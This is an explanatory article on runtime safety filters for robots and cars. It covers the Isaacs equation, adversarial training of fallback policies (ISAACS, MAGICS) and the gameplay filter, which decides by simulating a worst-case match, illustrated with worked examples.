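# Runtime safety filters that simulate worst-case futures against a learned adversary

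## What a runtime safety filter is

A runtime safety filter checks another controller's commands while a machine is running and replaces those that could lead to a failure the machine could no longer avoid. The machine might be a drone, a car or a walking robot. The supervised controller, which carries out the machine's task, is called the task policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state the machine can be in. The task policy can be a few lines of code, a large neural network or, as in the motor racing paper *Safety with Agency* (2025), a human driver.

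Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gameplay Filters* that making every controller safe by design becomes impractical once robots have to take on new jobs at short notice, because engineers would have to establish safety afresh for each one. Learned controllers add to the difficulty because nobody can certify the worst-case behaviour of a large network by inspecting it, as Weekly and Bayen (2026) point out in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*. They want a separate, model-based layer between such a network and the motors. Engineers can build that layer once for a given machine and set of conditions, then use it with any task policy, including one that is still learning by trial and error on the physical robot.

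This concentrates the hard part of the problem in the filter. Its designers must specify what counts as failure, how the machine responds to commands and how badly its surroundings may behave, and a mistake in any of these can void the protection. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, lists three practical requirements for effective filtering: answers within the control deadline, fresh estimates of the machine's state, and a feasible command to replace the unsafe one.

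### Monitor, fallback policy and rule for intervening

As a car approaches a parked lorry, its driving program proposes throttle and brake commands many times a second. Before each command takes effect, the filter works out what would happen if the car carried it out for one instant and then braked as hard as it could. If the car would still stop short of the lorry, the filter lets the command through. If not, the filter brakes the car immediately. This is safe because the check an instant earlier confirmed that there would be room to stop.

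Hard braking is the fallback policy, a controller designed only for safety that takes over when the filter intervenes. The monitor checks whether a proposed action is safe, here by calculating the stopping point. The third part, the intervention rule, is here a simple switch from the driving program to the brakes.

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, showed that a wide range of methods, developed in separate communities under different names, share this structure. They also proved that, with any of these methods, the machine stays safe forever, whatever the task policy proposes, if three conditions hold. First, the machine must start in a state where the fallback policy passes the monitor's check. Second, the monitor may approve an action only if the fallback policy could still prevent failure afterwards. Third, whenever the fallback policy's own action would pass the check,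 the rule for intervening must output some action that passes. The proof is by induction. Every approved action leads to a state where the fallback still works, so at the next check there is again at least one acceptable action. The filter keeps the fallback policy usable, though the policy may never run.

Their version of the braking car example is a robot crossing an unmapped building. The filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within space its sensors have already found to be free. New sensor readings only add to this known free space, so a stop that was possible remains possible. The proof assumes that nothing else in the building moves, so it would not hold if a person stepped out of a doorway.

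The rule for intervening affects the machine's everyday behavior. A plain switch intervenes as late as possible, but a task policy that keeps pushing toward danger will trigger it repeatedly, making the machine jerk between two controllers. Many filters therefore search for the command closest to the proposed one that still passes the check. A driving filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses a simpler method, mixing the proposed command with braking at a fixed ratio once the stopping margin falls below a threshold. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that researchers have put most of their effort into monitors and fallback policies and comparatively little into the intervention rule.

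### What counts as safe

To say precisely what the monitor should check, one needs a model of the machine. The usual one advances in discrete steps:

x' = f(x, u, d)

Here x is the state, a list of variables sufficient to predict what happens next, such as position, heading and speed. The action is u. The disturbance d is every influence the controller does not command, including wind, a shove, another vehicle, worn motors, and the difference between the model and the real machine. The function f maps x, u and d to x', the state one control cycle later.

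Nobody can predict d, but the designer can bound it by declaring a set D of disturbances that the machine has to withstand. A larger D is more likely to include the gust that would bring the drone down, but it makes safety harder to establish and restricts the task policy more. In their review, Hsu and colleagues mention the extreme case of the model f(x, u, d) = d with no restriction on d. This model can never be wrong about the future, but it is useless because under it any action might end in disaster.

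The designer also declares a failure set F, containing all states the system must never enter. For a legged robot, these might be falls. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart horizontally. Here F contains every state in which they are closer, and the second aircraft's manoeuvres are treated as the disturbance.

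Together with the permitted starting states, D and F form the core of the operational design domain, the declared conditions under which the system must stay safe. Nguyen and colleagues compare this domain to a social contract between the operator and the public. For a car that drives by camera, *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* also includes the perception software in the domain, because the monitor's outputs depend on it. Within such a domain, a safety guarantee has the form "no failure of type F as long as the disturbances stay within D". This condition answers the common complaint that safety guarantees promise the impossible, since a robot that falls after a harder shove than D allows has not refuted the guarantee. It also means that how useful the guarantee is depends on how realistic D is.

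Staying out of F at this moment is not enough. A drone flying fast at a wall has not crashed yet, but if it can no longer turn or stop in time, its state is already unsafe. The safe set, written Ω, leaves such states out. It contains all states from which some single policy can avoid failure forever under every allowed disturbance. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, define it this way:

Ω = { x : there is a control policy πᵘ such that, for all disturbance policies πᵈ and all times t, the state stays outside F }

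The order of "there is" and "for all" matters because it requires a single control policy to survive every disturbance policy. If the order were reversed, the controller could use a different policy against each disturbance policy. Suppose a robot on a narrow beam can survive a shove from the left only by leaning left beforehand, and a shove from the right only by leaning right beforehand. Under the reversed order, the robot would count as safe, since there is a suitable lean for each shove. No real controller can know which shove is coming, so the state does not belong in Ω. The single policy can still respond once a shove has moved the robot, because it sees the state at every step.

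It is easy to find a few safe states. For example, a robot at rest in a static room will never hit anything, though Hsu and colleagues note that customers may not accept a robot that never moves. Finding all of Ω is harder because its shape depends on every state variable at once. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed Ω for a simulated car on a race track and plotted it at several speeds. At higher speeds, the edge of the safe set is further from the edge of the track.

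### The perfect filter

Given Ω, the ideal filter passes a proposed action if every disturbance in D would leave the next state inside Ω, and otherwise substitutes an action with that property. Inside Ω such an action always exists, by the definition of the set. Hsu and colleagues prove in their review that this perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and no safe one, exists for any system described in the terms above. They also prove that it separates safety from performance, in the sense that a task policy that ignores safety and acts through the filter can achieve the best result available to any safe controller.

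Real filters fall short of this in two ways. In a false-safe error, the filter classifies an action or state as safe even though some allowed disturbance leads from it to failure. The opposite error is blocking something harmless. Wang and colleagues stress that the first is worse because it can cause a crash, while the second usually only hinders progress.

An overly strict filter does not always reduce task performance. In their race-track study, they put the same fixed driving controller behind several filters, ran 100 trials with each, and counted how many evenly spaced gates the car passed. The car passed 80 gates on average with the numerically computed safe set, and about 90 with a learned approximation that had a false-unsafe rate of about 37 per cent. It never crashed with either. This does not contradict the separation result, which concerns the best task policy for a given filter.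 A flawed fixed controller can get further behind a filter that is too strict.

### Safety as a game

The standard method for computing Ω treats safety as a game between two players, one choosing the actions and the other the disturbances. The second player wins if the state ever enters F. Rufus Isaacs, who developed the theory of such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, called a game with a yes-or-no outcome a "game of kind". He showed that one can solve it through a "game of degree", in which the players compete over a number.

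For safety the number comes from a margin function g(x), which is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. A typical choice is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The score of a whole run is the smallest margin that occurs at any time, in other words its closest call. The controller tries to make this score as large as possible and the opponent tries to make it as small as possible. Neither gains or loses anything except at the other's expense, which makes the game zero-sum. The value V(x) is the score that the controller can secure from state x against the worst opponent, and it satisfies the Isaacs equation:

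V(x) = max over u, min over d, of min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

The value of a state is the smaller of its current margin and the value of the next state, when the controller chooses the best action and the opponent then chooses the worst disturbance for that action.

The term f(x, u, d) is the state one step later, and V of that state is the smallest safety margin over the rest of the future if both sides play as well as they can. The inner min takes the smaller of this value and g(x), the current margin, so a comfortable margin later cannot make up for a collision now. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, adds up rewards over time and would let later rewards make up for the collision.

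The minimum over d comes next. It is inside the maximum over u, so the opponent chooses the disturbance after seeing the action. Real disturbances such as wind don't respond to the action in this way, but Bansal and colleagues explain that the assumption is still right for a guarantee, because one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for the chosen action and the controller has to be ready for it. The outermost term, the maximum over u, is the controller's choice of the best action under these conditions. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) moves g(x) outside both choices, which doesn't change the result because g(x) depends on neither u nor d.

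A solution V to the equation is enough to build the perfect filter. The safe set consists of the states where V(x) is zero or more, and the best possible fallback is the action that attains the maximum in the equation. To monitor a proposed action u, the filter computes the smallest value of V(f(x, u, d)) over all d in D and passes the action if that value is zero or more.

### Why exact solutions stop at about six variables

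V appears on both sides of the equation, so solving it takes repeated updates. The procedure divides the state space into a grid, starts with V equal to g in every cell, and applies the right-hand side until the values settle. Each pass extends the lookahead by one step. This is the grid-based form of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It handles strongly nonlinear machines and safe sets of any shape, and its error shrinks toward zero as the grid gets finer.

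Its weakness is that every additional variable multiplies the number of cells. Wang and colleagues modeled a race car with five variables on a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million in all. In the *ISAACS* study, Hsu and colleagues stored about 91 million values (0.7 gigabytes) for a different five-variable car. Six variables is roughly the limit on standard hardware. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an accurate model needs 12 variables for a flying drone and 30 to 50 for a legged robot. The four-legged robots in their experiments have 36: the position and orientation of the body, the rates at which these change, and the angle and speed of each of twelve joints. With only ten points per variable, a grid for these robots would have 10³⁶ cells.

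Faster computers help only to a limited extent. Weekly and Bayen's graphics-processor program solves a three-variable pursuit problem 112 times a second and a four-variable one, with nearly a million cells, 61 times a second. Such calculations used to take minutes or hours, so engineers did them once, in advance. Repeating them while the robot moves is useful when the wind or the obstacles change. But the program handles only two to four variables, and the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

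Another option is to describe the robot with fewer variables. A walking robot close to its normal gait behaves much like a pendulum, and earlier filters for legged robots relied on simplified models of this general kind. Nguyen and colleagues object that such a filter stops working when a shove or rough ground pushes the robot outside the region where the simple model holds, which is when the robot most needs the filter.

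The remaining option is to approximate the exact solution, often with neural networks. An actor is a network that serves as a policy and outputs an action for each state. A critic is a network that estimates how good the outcome will be after a given action in a given state. These networks are small. Those in the *ISAACS* study by Hsu and colleagues take up 284 kilobytes, compared with 0.7 gigabytes for the grid. But they can be wrong in states nobody has checked, so a filter that relies on them directly has no safety guarantee. Some filters therefore test a learned fallback policy at runtime with a rollout, a step-by-step simulation of one possible future from the current state.

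The approaches differ mainly in how they judge a proposed action when computing V is infeasible. A filter can simulate the action followed by the fallback policy against an adversary trained to cause failures, and allow the action if the simulated machine reaches a state that a simple controller can keep safe. It can use a safety critic's estimate instead of a simulation. It can account for every disturbance in D, either by using a shield built from a formal model or by computing a region that contains every state the machine could reach. Or it can estimate the probability of failure instead of considering the worst case, and accept actions for which that probability is low enough.

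## Training a fallback policy against an adversary

Engineers usually train the fallback policy and the adversary for simulated matches in one run, in which the two neural networks play against each other in a simulator. If the adversary is weak, later matches will make actions look safer than they are. If the fallback policy is weak, the filter will block actions that a better fallback would have made safe.

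Domain randomization is a simpler way to prepare a policy for rough conditions. It trains the policy in a simulator whose conditions change at random, and needs no second policy. The term usually refers to varying physical parameters such as mass and friction, as in *Taming the Adversary* (2026), but Hsu and colleagues also use it for drawing the disturbance d uniformly from the allowed set D. However, the policy learns to do well on average over the random draws, which hardly ever include the worst case. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the chance of drawing the worst case falls exponentially with the number of disturbance variables. Suppose a push topples a robot only if each of the six numbers describing it lies in the worst tenth of its range. One random draw in a million will meet this condition. If the push also has to last for several steps, with a fresh draw at each, training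 will practically never include it. An adversary can find such a push gradually, because it learns from each game which disturbances brought the robot closer to falling.

Training an opponent for this purpose goes back to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017). They treated simulator errors as extra forces on the robot and trained a second policy to apply the most harmful forces. The two policies competed over ordinary reward. ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety) keeps the opponent, but its players compete over the smallest safety margin during a run, so training approximates a solution of the Isaacs equation.

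### Three networks and a simulator

ISAACS trains a critic and two actors, the fallback policy πᵘ and the adversary πᵈ. The critic takes a state x, an action u and a disturbance d, and outputs Q(x, u, d), an estimate of the value of the next state if both actors continue with their current policies. Each actor takes the state and outputs a probability distribution, from which the program draws an action for the fallback policy or a disturbance for the adversary.

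Hsu and colleagues developed the method on a simulated robot car half a metre long, driving down a straight road 1.2 metres wide with five box-shaped obstacles. The adversary adds a bounded error to the rate of change of each of the car's five state variables. The margin g(x) is the smallest of the distance to the nearest obstacle, the distance to the edge of the road, and the angle the car could still turn before it pointed straight across the road. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that the designer still sets the limits within which the adversary learns to choose disturbances.

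Hsu and colleagues first trained a fallback policy without any disturbance, then froze it and trained an adversary to attack it. After that, they trained the two together in episodes of 200 steps, with each step representing a tenth of a second.

At the start of each episode, the program draws a starting state and picks an adversary from a stored collection. At every step, the two policies supply u and d, and the simulator computes the next state x'. The program saves the transition (x, u, d, x', g'), where g' is the margin at x', in a replay buffer. Training draws random batches from this buffer, so each simulated step can be used in many updates. The program needs only the simulator's output, not its equations, so Nguyen and colleagues could use an off-the-shelf physics engine to train policies for their four-legged robots.

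### The discounted target

For each transition in a batch, the program computes the number that the critic should have predicted. This target is

y = (1 − γ) g' + γ min{ g', Q(x', u', d') }

Here u' and d' are the actions the current policies would take in state x', and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The Q on the right comes from a second copy of the critic that changes slowly, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. The program then adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared error (Q(x, u, d) − y)².

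Suppose the car is 0.8 metres from the nearest obstacle after a step, and the critic's copy predicts a closest approach of 0.3 metres from there on. With γ = 0.9, the target is

y = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × min{0.8, 0.3} = 0.08 + 0.27 = 0.35

If the critic predicted 0.5 for this transition, the update lowers its prediction toward 0.35. Over many updates, the low values near an obstacle spread backward to the states from which the car ran into it.

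Without the discount, the target would have been 0.3, the value given by the Isaacs equation. The discount is used because the undiscounted equation has false solutions. For example, V = −100 in every state satisfies it, since the smaller of −100 and any realistic margin is −100. Grid methods avoid these solutions by starting from V = g, but a neural network starts from random weights. The discounted target rules out the false solutions by mixing some of the actual margin into every update.

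Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, use nearly the same target, with the current margin in place of the next one. They prove that each full update multiplies the largest gap between any two estimates by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to the same answer from any starting point. For systems with finitely many states and actions, they also prove convergence for a procedure that alternates between evaluating a policy against its worst adversary and improving it. That proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each state, so it does not apply to a neural network, where correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

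The discount also makes the critic too optimistic. Suppose the car is again 0.8 metres from the obstacle but can no longer avoid it, and the critic's copy correctly predicts a margin of −0.05. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.08 − 0.045 = 0.035, which is positive, so the unsafe state is marked as safe. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.008 − 0.0495 = −0.0415, which is correctly negative. Li and colleagues prove that the discounted values approach the true ones as γ approaches 1, so γ has to end up very close to 1.

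### Opposed losses and unequal schedules

Both actors learn from the critic. The fallback policy adjusts its weights to reduce the average of

−Q(x, ũ, d) + αᵘ log πᵘ(ũ | x)

and the adversary adjusts its own to reduce the average of

Q(x, u, d̃) + αᵈ log πᵈ(d̃ | x)

The tilde marks a new sample from the policy being trained, while the other inputs come from the replay buffer. Q has opposite signs in the two losses, so the fallback policy moves toward actions the critic rates as safer, and the adversary moves toward disturbances the critic rates as more dangerous. The logarithm terms penalize a policy for becoming too predictable, so it keeps exploring. Their weights αᵘ and αᵈ shrink during training.

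ISAACS updates the critic and the adversary several times for each update of the fallback policy. In the Isaacs equation, the opponent chooses the disturbance after seeing the action, but the adversary network in ISAACS receives only the state. Holding the fallback policy fixed between its updates compensates for this by giving the network time to adapt to the action that policy takes in each state.

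Without this head start, the fallback policy could exploit gaps in the adversary's strategy. A robot that has only been shoved from the right could learn to lean right all the time. Once the adversary switched sides, the robot would learn to lean left, and training could keep alternating between the two without ever finding a stance that withstands shoves from both sides.

According to *Taming the Adversary*, the adversary in the 2017 method can converge faster than the policy it attacks, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. A policy that falls in every episode, whatever it does, gets little information about which actions help. The head start that Hsu and colleagues give the fallback policy may reduce this problem, because the adversary never faces an untrained policy.

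### A leaderboard of past opponents

Even well-timed adversarial training can produce a policy that does well against its current adversary and few others. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* by swapping adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random seed. A policy trained against a single adversary scored well against it but extremely badly against adversaries from other runs. Policies trained against three adversaries still performed well in most of the swaps. A policy can therefore score well at the end of training and still lose easily to another adversary.

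ISAACS guards against this with a leaderboard of past fallback policies and adversaries. Periodically, the program adds the current version of each, plays several episodes for every new pairing, and records how often those episodes end in failure. It ranks each policy by its win rate against all stored opponents. When a list exceeds its fixed capacity, the program drops the lowest-ranked policy.

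The stored adversaries then supply the opponents for new episodes. The program picks adversary i, whose total win rate is mᵢ, with probability

exp(mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ)

This formula, called a softmax, turns scores into probabilities that favour high scores without excluding low ones. If three adversaries have totals of 2, 1 and 0, the program picks them in about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of episodes. If the fallback policy learned to beat the newest attack but forgot how to handle an older one, it would soon face that older attack again. Its loss also includes older attacks directly, because the disturbances in that loss come from the replay buffer.

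Some evidence supports favouring strong opponents over treating all of them alike. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) compared its method of training against a group of adversaries with that of Vinitsky and colleagues, which averages over the group. The newer method was more robust under disturbance, and the paper concludes that simple averaging can weaken a policy. One possible explanation is that easy opponents may take up training time without exposing weaknesses. However, the experiments concerned ordinary reward and did not test the softmax rule in ISAACS.

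### From avoiding failure to reaching safety

For their four-legged robots, Nguyen and colleagues changed the objective of the game between the fallback policy and the adversary. The fallback policy now has to bring the robot, without failing on the way, into a target set of states where a simple known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. Their target set contains low, nearly motionless stances with all four feet on the ground.

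This needs a second margin function ℓ(x), which is zero or positive inside the target set and negative outside. The score of a run is

max over t of min{ ℓ(x_t), smallest g(x_s) for s up to t }

For each time t, the inner part takes the smaller of the target margin at that moment and the worst safety margin so far. The maximum then picks the best moment. A robot that reaches a stable stance after falling still gets a negative score, because the fall remains in its record. The critic's target becomes

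y = γ min{ g', max{ ℓ', Q(x', u', d') } } + (1 − γ) min{ ℓ', g' }

where ℓ' is the target margin at the next state. The max gives the robot credit either for being in the target set already or for being able to get there later.

The designers have to express both sets as numbers. For the failure margin, Nguyen and colleagues drew a box around the robot's torso and took the height of the box's lowest corner minus 10 centimetres, or the height of the lowest knee minus 5 centimetres, whichever was smaller. For the target margin, they required the torso to move at no more than 0.2 metres per second along each axis and turn at no more than 10 degrees per second about each axis. They also set upper limits on the height of the torso and feet.

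Consider a stumbling robot whose lowest torso corner is 22 centimetres above the ground, with its knees well clear, so that g' = 0.12. It is drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second, and this is the condition it misses by most, so ℓ' = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. If the critic's copy predicts a final score of 0.04 and γ = 0.9, then

y = 0.9 × min{0.12, max{−0.3, 0.04}} + 0.1 × min{−0.3, 0.12} = 0.036 − 0.03 = 0.006

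In the reach-avoid version, the discount lowers the target from 0.04 to 0.006. The extra term scores the robot as if the run ended immediately, so a robot that is still stumbling counts as not having reached safety. This makes the target more cautious. In the avoid-only version, the same term makes the target more optimistic, because it treats a car that has not yet crashed as if it never will.

On the physical robot, policies trained only to avoid failure overreacted and flipped the robot over before the experimenters had applied any force. Policies trained with the reach-avoid objective brought it to a stable stance, probably because the avoid-only score rewards keeping the torso and knees high off the ground but doesn't reward slowing down.

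The missing target set can't be the whole explanation, though. Nguyen and colleagues also trained policies with a conventional reward of +1 inside the target set, −1 in the failure set and 0 everywhere else, and these flipped over too. When a robot stumbles, this reward stays at 0 until the robot has either recovered or fallen, whereas the margins measure at every step how close it is to both. In simulation, training with the margins also produced robust policies in fewer episodes.

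### Who moves first, and what converges

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that training has no strong convergence guarantee and that the adversary will probably be suboptimal in parts of the state space. In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved a limited convergence result for a modified form of the algorithm.

They describe training as a Stackelberg game, in which the players move in a fixed order and each takes account of how the later ones will respond. The critic leads, the fallback policy follows, and the adversary moves last. Let ω, θ and ψ be the weights of the three networks in that order. L is the critic's squared error, and J is the critic's average safety estimate plus the terms that encourage exploration. The players then solve these problems:

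critic: minimize L(ω, θ, ψ), given how both actors respond to ω

fallback policy: maximize J(ω, θ, ψ), given how the adversary responds to θ

adversary: minimize J(ω, θ, ψ)

ISAACS lets the adversary adapt by giving it more updates. MAGICS gives it larger ones:

θ ← θ + a ∂J/∂θ

ψ ← ψ − τ a ∂J/∂ψ

Here a is the fallback policy's learning rate, which sets the size of its steps, and the adversary's learning rate is τ times a.

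A toy game in which each player has a single weight shows why τ matters. Let J = 3θ² + 4θψ + ψ². If ψ is fixed, the fallback policy can always gain by moving θ far enough from zero. But the adversary's best reply to any θ is ψ = −2θ, which turns J into −θ², so θ = 0 is the best choice against an adversary that replies promptly. With equal learning rates, the adversary adapts too slowly and both weights diverge. With τ above 3 and small steps, both settle at zero. This is a minimax solution, where the fallback policy's worst case is as good as possible.

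MAGICS also changes how the critic learns. Any change in the critic's weights alters what the two actors are aiming for, and their response alters the critic's error. ISAACS ignores this effect, while MAGICS includes it in the gradient:

dL/dω = ∂L/∂ω + (dθ*/dω) ∂L/∂θ + (dψ*/dω) ∂L/∂ψ

where θ* and ψ* are the actors' responses to ω. Computing these responses requires second derivatives with respect to the weights of both actors. In the version built on soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm that ISAACS also uses, this made each gradient step about 10.5 times as expensive as an ordinary one. An approximation brought the factor down to about 1.8.

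The convergence theorem concerns a strict local minimax solution, where no small change to the adversary's weights lowers J, and no small change to the fallback policy's weights raises J once the adversary has replied. If such a point exists and training starts close enough to it, the weights converge to it with probability one, provided that τ exceeds a finite threshold and the ratio of the critic's learning rate to the actors' rates shrinks to zero. The theorem also requires technical assumptions about smoothness and noise. Wang and Hu's team also prove that, for large enough τ, points where the gradients are zero but which are not minimax solutions are unstable, so a small perturbation lets training escape from them.

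### What "local" leaves out

The word "local" means that the theorem covers only training that starts near a solution, and that this solution may be only locally optimal. The theorem gives no bound on how near the start must be, so engineers can't tell whether their initial weights are close enough. If they aren't, training may find a different solution or keep oscillating.

When training converges, the adversary is only known to be as good as other adversaries with nearly the same weights. It might have learned the best angle for pushing the robot backward, while a different attack, such as a sideways shove just as a foot leaves the ground, would topple the robot. The filter can still make false-safe errors even if training converges as the theorem guarantees.

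Convergence of the weights doesn't make the critic's estimates correct either. The critic's error at the solution is smaller than for nearby weights but need not be zero. The threshold for τ is also hard to know in practice, because it depends on the shape of J near a solution that training has not yet found. The proof also assumes that errors in the gradients average out to zero, but the lower-compute approximation to the second derivatives may introduce a consistent bias.

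MAGICS did better overall in the experiments, but they don't show that its unequal learning rates are the reason. In one experiment, controllers had to swing up a simulated pendulum and balance it while a second policy tried to knock it down. Wang and colleagues tested controllers from three training methods against disturbance policies from all three. With A2C, another standard learning algorithm, the MAGICS controllers won 67 to 79 per cent of games, depending on the opponent, and a baseline with equal learning rates won 53 to 60 per cent. A version with unequal rates but without the critic's lead won 36 to 41 per cent. With soft actor-critic, the advantage of MAGICS over the baseline shrank to about five percentage points or less.

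They also compared MAGICS with ISAACS on a physical four-legged robot, after training both for 1.5 million steps against forces of up to 50 newtons. With the MAGICS policy, the robot withstood 25 seconds of tugging that peaked above 120 newtons, but it fell under a lower peak force when using the ISAACS policy. A person pulled the robot by hand, so the two policies did not face identical forces, which makes this demonstration weaker evidence than the simulated tournaments.

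### An adversary that responds to any action

Even an adversary that is perfect against the trained fallback policy may be weak against other actions. This matters because a filter has to evaluate the task policy's actions, and sometimes modified versions of them. Suppose the fallback policy always braces to the left, and the adversary has learned to shove from the right. If the filter evaluates an action that braces to the right, the most dangerous shove may come from the left. An adversary whose only input is the state can't adjust to that action, so it will still shove from the right.

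Oh and colleagues therefore give the adversary the action as an input, so that it computes d from both x and u. They first train it together with the critic and the fallback policy, using unequal learning rates as in MAGICS. They then train another disturbance policy as a best response, meaning that it learns to choose the most harmful disturbance given the other player's action. For each pair of state and action, this is the disturbance that minimizes Q(x, u, d). The pairs come from controllers saved at different stages of several training runs with different random seeds, so the new policy learns to respond to half-trained controllers as well as to the final one.

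The extra training brings the adversary closer to satisfying the Isaacs equation, which requires a worst disturbance for every action, not only for the actions of one policy. It also saves time when the filter runs, because a single evaluation of the trained network replaces the search for each candidate action's worst disturbance.

The guarantee that Oh and colleagues prove is again local. If the disturbance policy is locally optimal and an action passes the critic's check against it, the action also passes against all disturbance policies with sufficiently similar weights. The saved controllers may not cover everything a new task policy might do. The adversary also learns by lowering the critic's estimate, so it can miss a dangerous disturbance that the critic wrongly rates as harmless.

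## Deciding by a simulated worst-case match

Training produces a fallback policy, an adversary and a critic. The gameplay filter, which Nguyen and colleagues presented at the 2024 Conference on Robot Learning, needs only the fallback policy, the adversary and a simulator at runtime. Before the task policy acts, the filter simulates a short match from the robot's current state. The match starts with the task policy's proposed action, then the fallback policy takes over, and the adversary chooses every disturbance. If the simulated robot safely reaches the target set, the filter allows the proposed action. Otherwise it switches to the fallback policy.

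### The decision rule

The match can run in the same simulator as the training. In pseudocode, with T for the target set and H for the horizon (the largest number of steps a match can last), the rule is:

```
MATCH(x):
    s ← x
    for k = 0 to H − 1:
        if k = 0:   u ← task_policy(s)
        else:       u ← fallback_policy(s)
        d ← adversary(s)
        s ← f(s, u, d)
        if s is in F:   return FAILED
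        if s is in T:   return REACHED
    return OUT_OF_TIME

FILTER(x):
    if MATCH(x) = REACHED:   apply task_policy(x)
    else if x is in T:       apply target_controller(x)
    else:                    apply fallback_policy(x)
```

MATCH, the reach-avoid test, succeeds as soon as the simulated state enters T, provided no earlier state was in F. Nguyen and colleagues set H to 300 steps, or three seconds of motion. Their rule returns the same answer for a match that ends in failure and one that runs out of time. The pseudocode distinguishes the two because running out of time doesn't show that the state would enter F.

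When the filter intervenes, the learned fallback policy controls the robot outside T, while a simple controller is enough inside T. On the four-legged robots, the simple controller holds the legs in a fixed stance. The simulated match doesn't require this controller, because it can stop once the simulated robot reaches T.

### A car, a wall and uncertain brakes

In a simple example, a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall 19 metres away. Its brakes should slow it at 5 m/s², but they may deliver anything from 4 to 6 m/s², depending on wear and the road surface. This range is the disturbance set D. The car is in the failure set if it touches the wall and in the target set if it has stopped short of it. The fallback policy brakes as hard as it can. The horizon is eight half-second steps, or four seconds.

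The task policy's proposed action is to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one half-second step. The car would cover 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 metres in that step and reach 11 m/s. Stopping from speed v at deceleration b takes v²/(2b) metres. With the expected brakes, stopping adds 121/10 = 12.1 metres, for a total of 17.35 metres. With the weakest brakes, it adds 121/8 = 15.1 metres, for a total of 20.4 metres.

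| Braking strength | Distance if the car accelerates first | Distance if it brakes at once |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 15.3 m | 8.3 m |
| 5 m/s² (expected) | 17.35 m | 10.0 m |
| 4 m/s² (worst) | 20.4 m | 12.5 m |

A good adversary picks 4 m/s², and the simulated car hits the wall at 3.3 m/s, about 2.4 seconds into the match. The filter therefore rejects the acceleration and brakes, which stops the car within 12.5 metres even in the worst case. Model predictive shielding, an earlier method that runs the same check without disturbances, would let the car accelerate, because with the expected brakes the car stops 1.65 metres short of the wall.

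The filter can brake without running another match because the previous check already included this braking, as in the induction proof by Hsu and colleagues. Half a second ago, the car was 24 metres from the wall and the task policy proposed holding its speed. The filter simulated 5 metres at constant speed and then 12.5 metres of braking. The total of 17.5 metres was less than 24, so the filter allowed the action.

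The proof also requires the robot to start where the fallback policy works, so Nguyen and colleagues advise designers to make T large enough to contain every possible starting state.

### Why the match has to end in the target set

A more permissive filter could pass any action whose match contains no failure within the horizon, but this would be dangerous if the horizon were too short. Suppose the car's filter simulated only two seconds ahead. After two seconds of the match with the weakest brakes, the car has travelled 17.25 metres and is still moving at 5 m/s. It hasn't hit the wall, so the permissive filter would let it accelerate. By the next check, the car would be 13.75 metres from the wall at 11 m/s, and the weakest brakes could no longer stop it in time. The reach-avoid test rejects the acceleration because the car is still moving after two seconds.

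The simulation can stop once the robot reaches T, since the robot can stay safe there indefinitely. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the reach-avoid test is stricter than only requiring the robot to avoid failure. They accept this because designers rarely know in advance how far ahead a filter must look, and when in doubt they would rather have it intervene too often than too late.

Designers can usually find a suitable T without solving the whole safety problem. Many robots have a resting position or a steady cruising state that a simple feedback controller can maintain, and most walking robots come with a built-in controller for a default stance. For a self-driving car, T might contain the states in which it has pulled over. Nguyen and colleagues chose T for their robots by experiment and did not prove that the stance controller keeps the robot inside T under every force in D. In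 physical tests, however, the controller withstood pulls of about 140 newtons or more from each direction they tried, while the forces in D went up to only 50 newtons.

A larger T makes the test easier to pass, because the fallback policy has less far to go. If T were the whole safe set, every safe action would leave the robot in T after one step, every match would end immediately, and the filter would be perfect. With a small T, the filter can reject an action even though the robot could stay safe, because the fallback policy can't reach T in time. For example, a car on a long bridge without a hard shoulder may be safe in its lane but have nowhere to pull over within the next few seconds.

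Nguyen and colleagues argue that this gap closes as the horizon grows, if the designers choose T well. A walking robot that can avoid falling can normally also reach a stable stance, given enough time. With an exact solution of the reach-avoid game, a match would succeed if and only if the robot could safely reach T within H steps. For a long enough horizon, this is almost the same as being able to stay safe at all.

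The robot may enter T at any step of the match. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice in predictive control, where the planned motion must be in a safe terminal set at the end of the horizon. Their version accepts more actions and often lets the computer stop a match early.

### Deciding every L steps

The robot keeps moving while a match is computed, so in a second version of the filter each decision applies to L steps. A match that starts at step 0 finishes by step L, and its result determines which policy controls the robot from step L to step 2L − 1. The next match starts at step L and determines control for steps 2L to 3L − 1. Nguyen and colleagues used L = 10 on the physical robots. A separate computer ran the matches, and the wireless connection caused about 70 per cent of the delay.

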